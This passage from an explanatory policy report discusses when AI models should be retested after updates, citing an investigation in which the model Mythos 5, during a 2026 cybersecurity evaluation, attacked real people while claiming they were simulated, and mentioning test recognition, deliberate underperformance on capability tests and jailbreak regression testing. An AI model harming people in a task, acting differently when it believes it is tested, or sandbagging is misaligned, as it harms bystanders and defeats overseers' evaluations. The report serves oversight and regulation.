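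The objection is less serious when a test finds bad behaviour. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating undesired behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

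A failure in a repeat test should count heavily, and more than a clean result, especially if the new version recognises tests more often than the old one. A company should not loosen its safeguards because of a clean result alone. Test recognition is less of a problem for jailbreak tests than for tests of a model's own conduct, because if a tester obtains a dangerous answer, a criminal probably could too, whether or not the model recognised the test. Capability tests still have to guard against deliberately poor answers.

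### Proposals for a clearer trigger

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would replace a company's general judgement with something easier to check. Under Abraham and Bucknall's scheme, how much a developer has to do would depend on measured changes in the model's behaviour, and *RADE*'s drift score could be used to measure them. OpenAI already does some of this. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, it describes regression tests that check whether the model resists jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods. A regulator could ask for the results of these tests after every update, and OpenAI would not have to invent a new procedure.

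An old jailbreak that no longer works shows only that the developer has fixed that one. A better trigger for retesting would also include some attacks the developer has not seen.

An independent party would have to hold those unseen attacks and check the results. Support for independent verification comes mainly from civil society and researchers. Besides The Future Society, the backers of November's open letter to EU leaders include CeSIA, Pour Demain, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, according to Uuk. They also want the EU to follow its requests for information with its own evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary. The letter does not define a material change, but verified results would make it much harder for a company to dismiss a measured decline as immaterial.

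For high-risk systems, Schnurr makes the more cautious proposal that the Commission publish examples. This would suit small vendors, since few can afford a statistical test of every update.

The European Commission could be more specific in a template it is already drafting. Some organisations that use high-risk systems will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before deployment, and update the assessment if relevant elements change. Uuk reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. The template covers a written assessment, not an adversarial test, but it could list the changes that make an old assessment unreliable, such as a new language model or a new group of applicants. The hiring tool's provider could use the same list to decide when to repeat adversarial testing of the tool.
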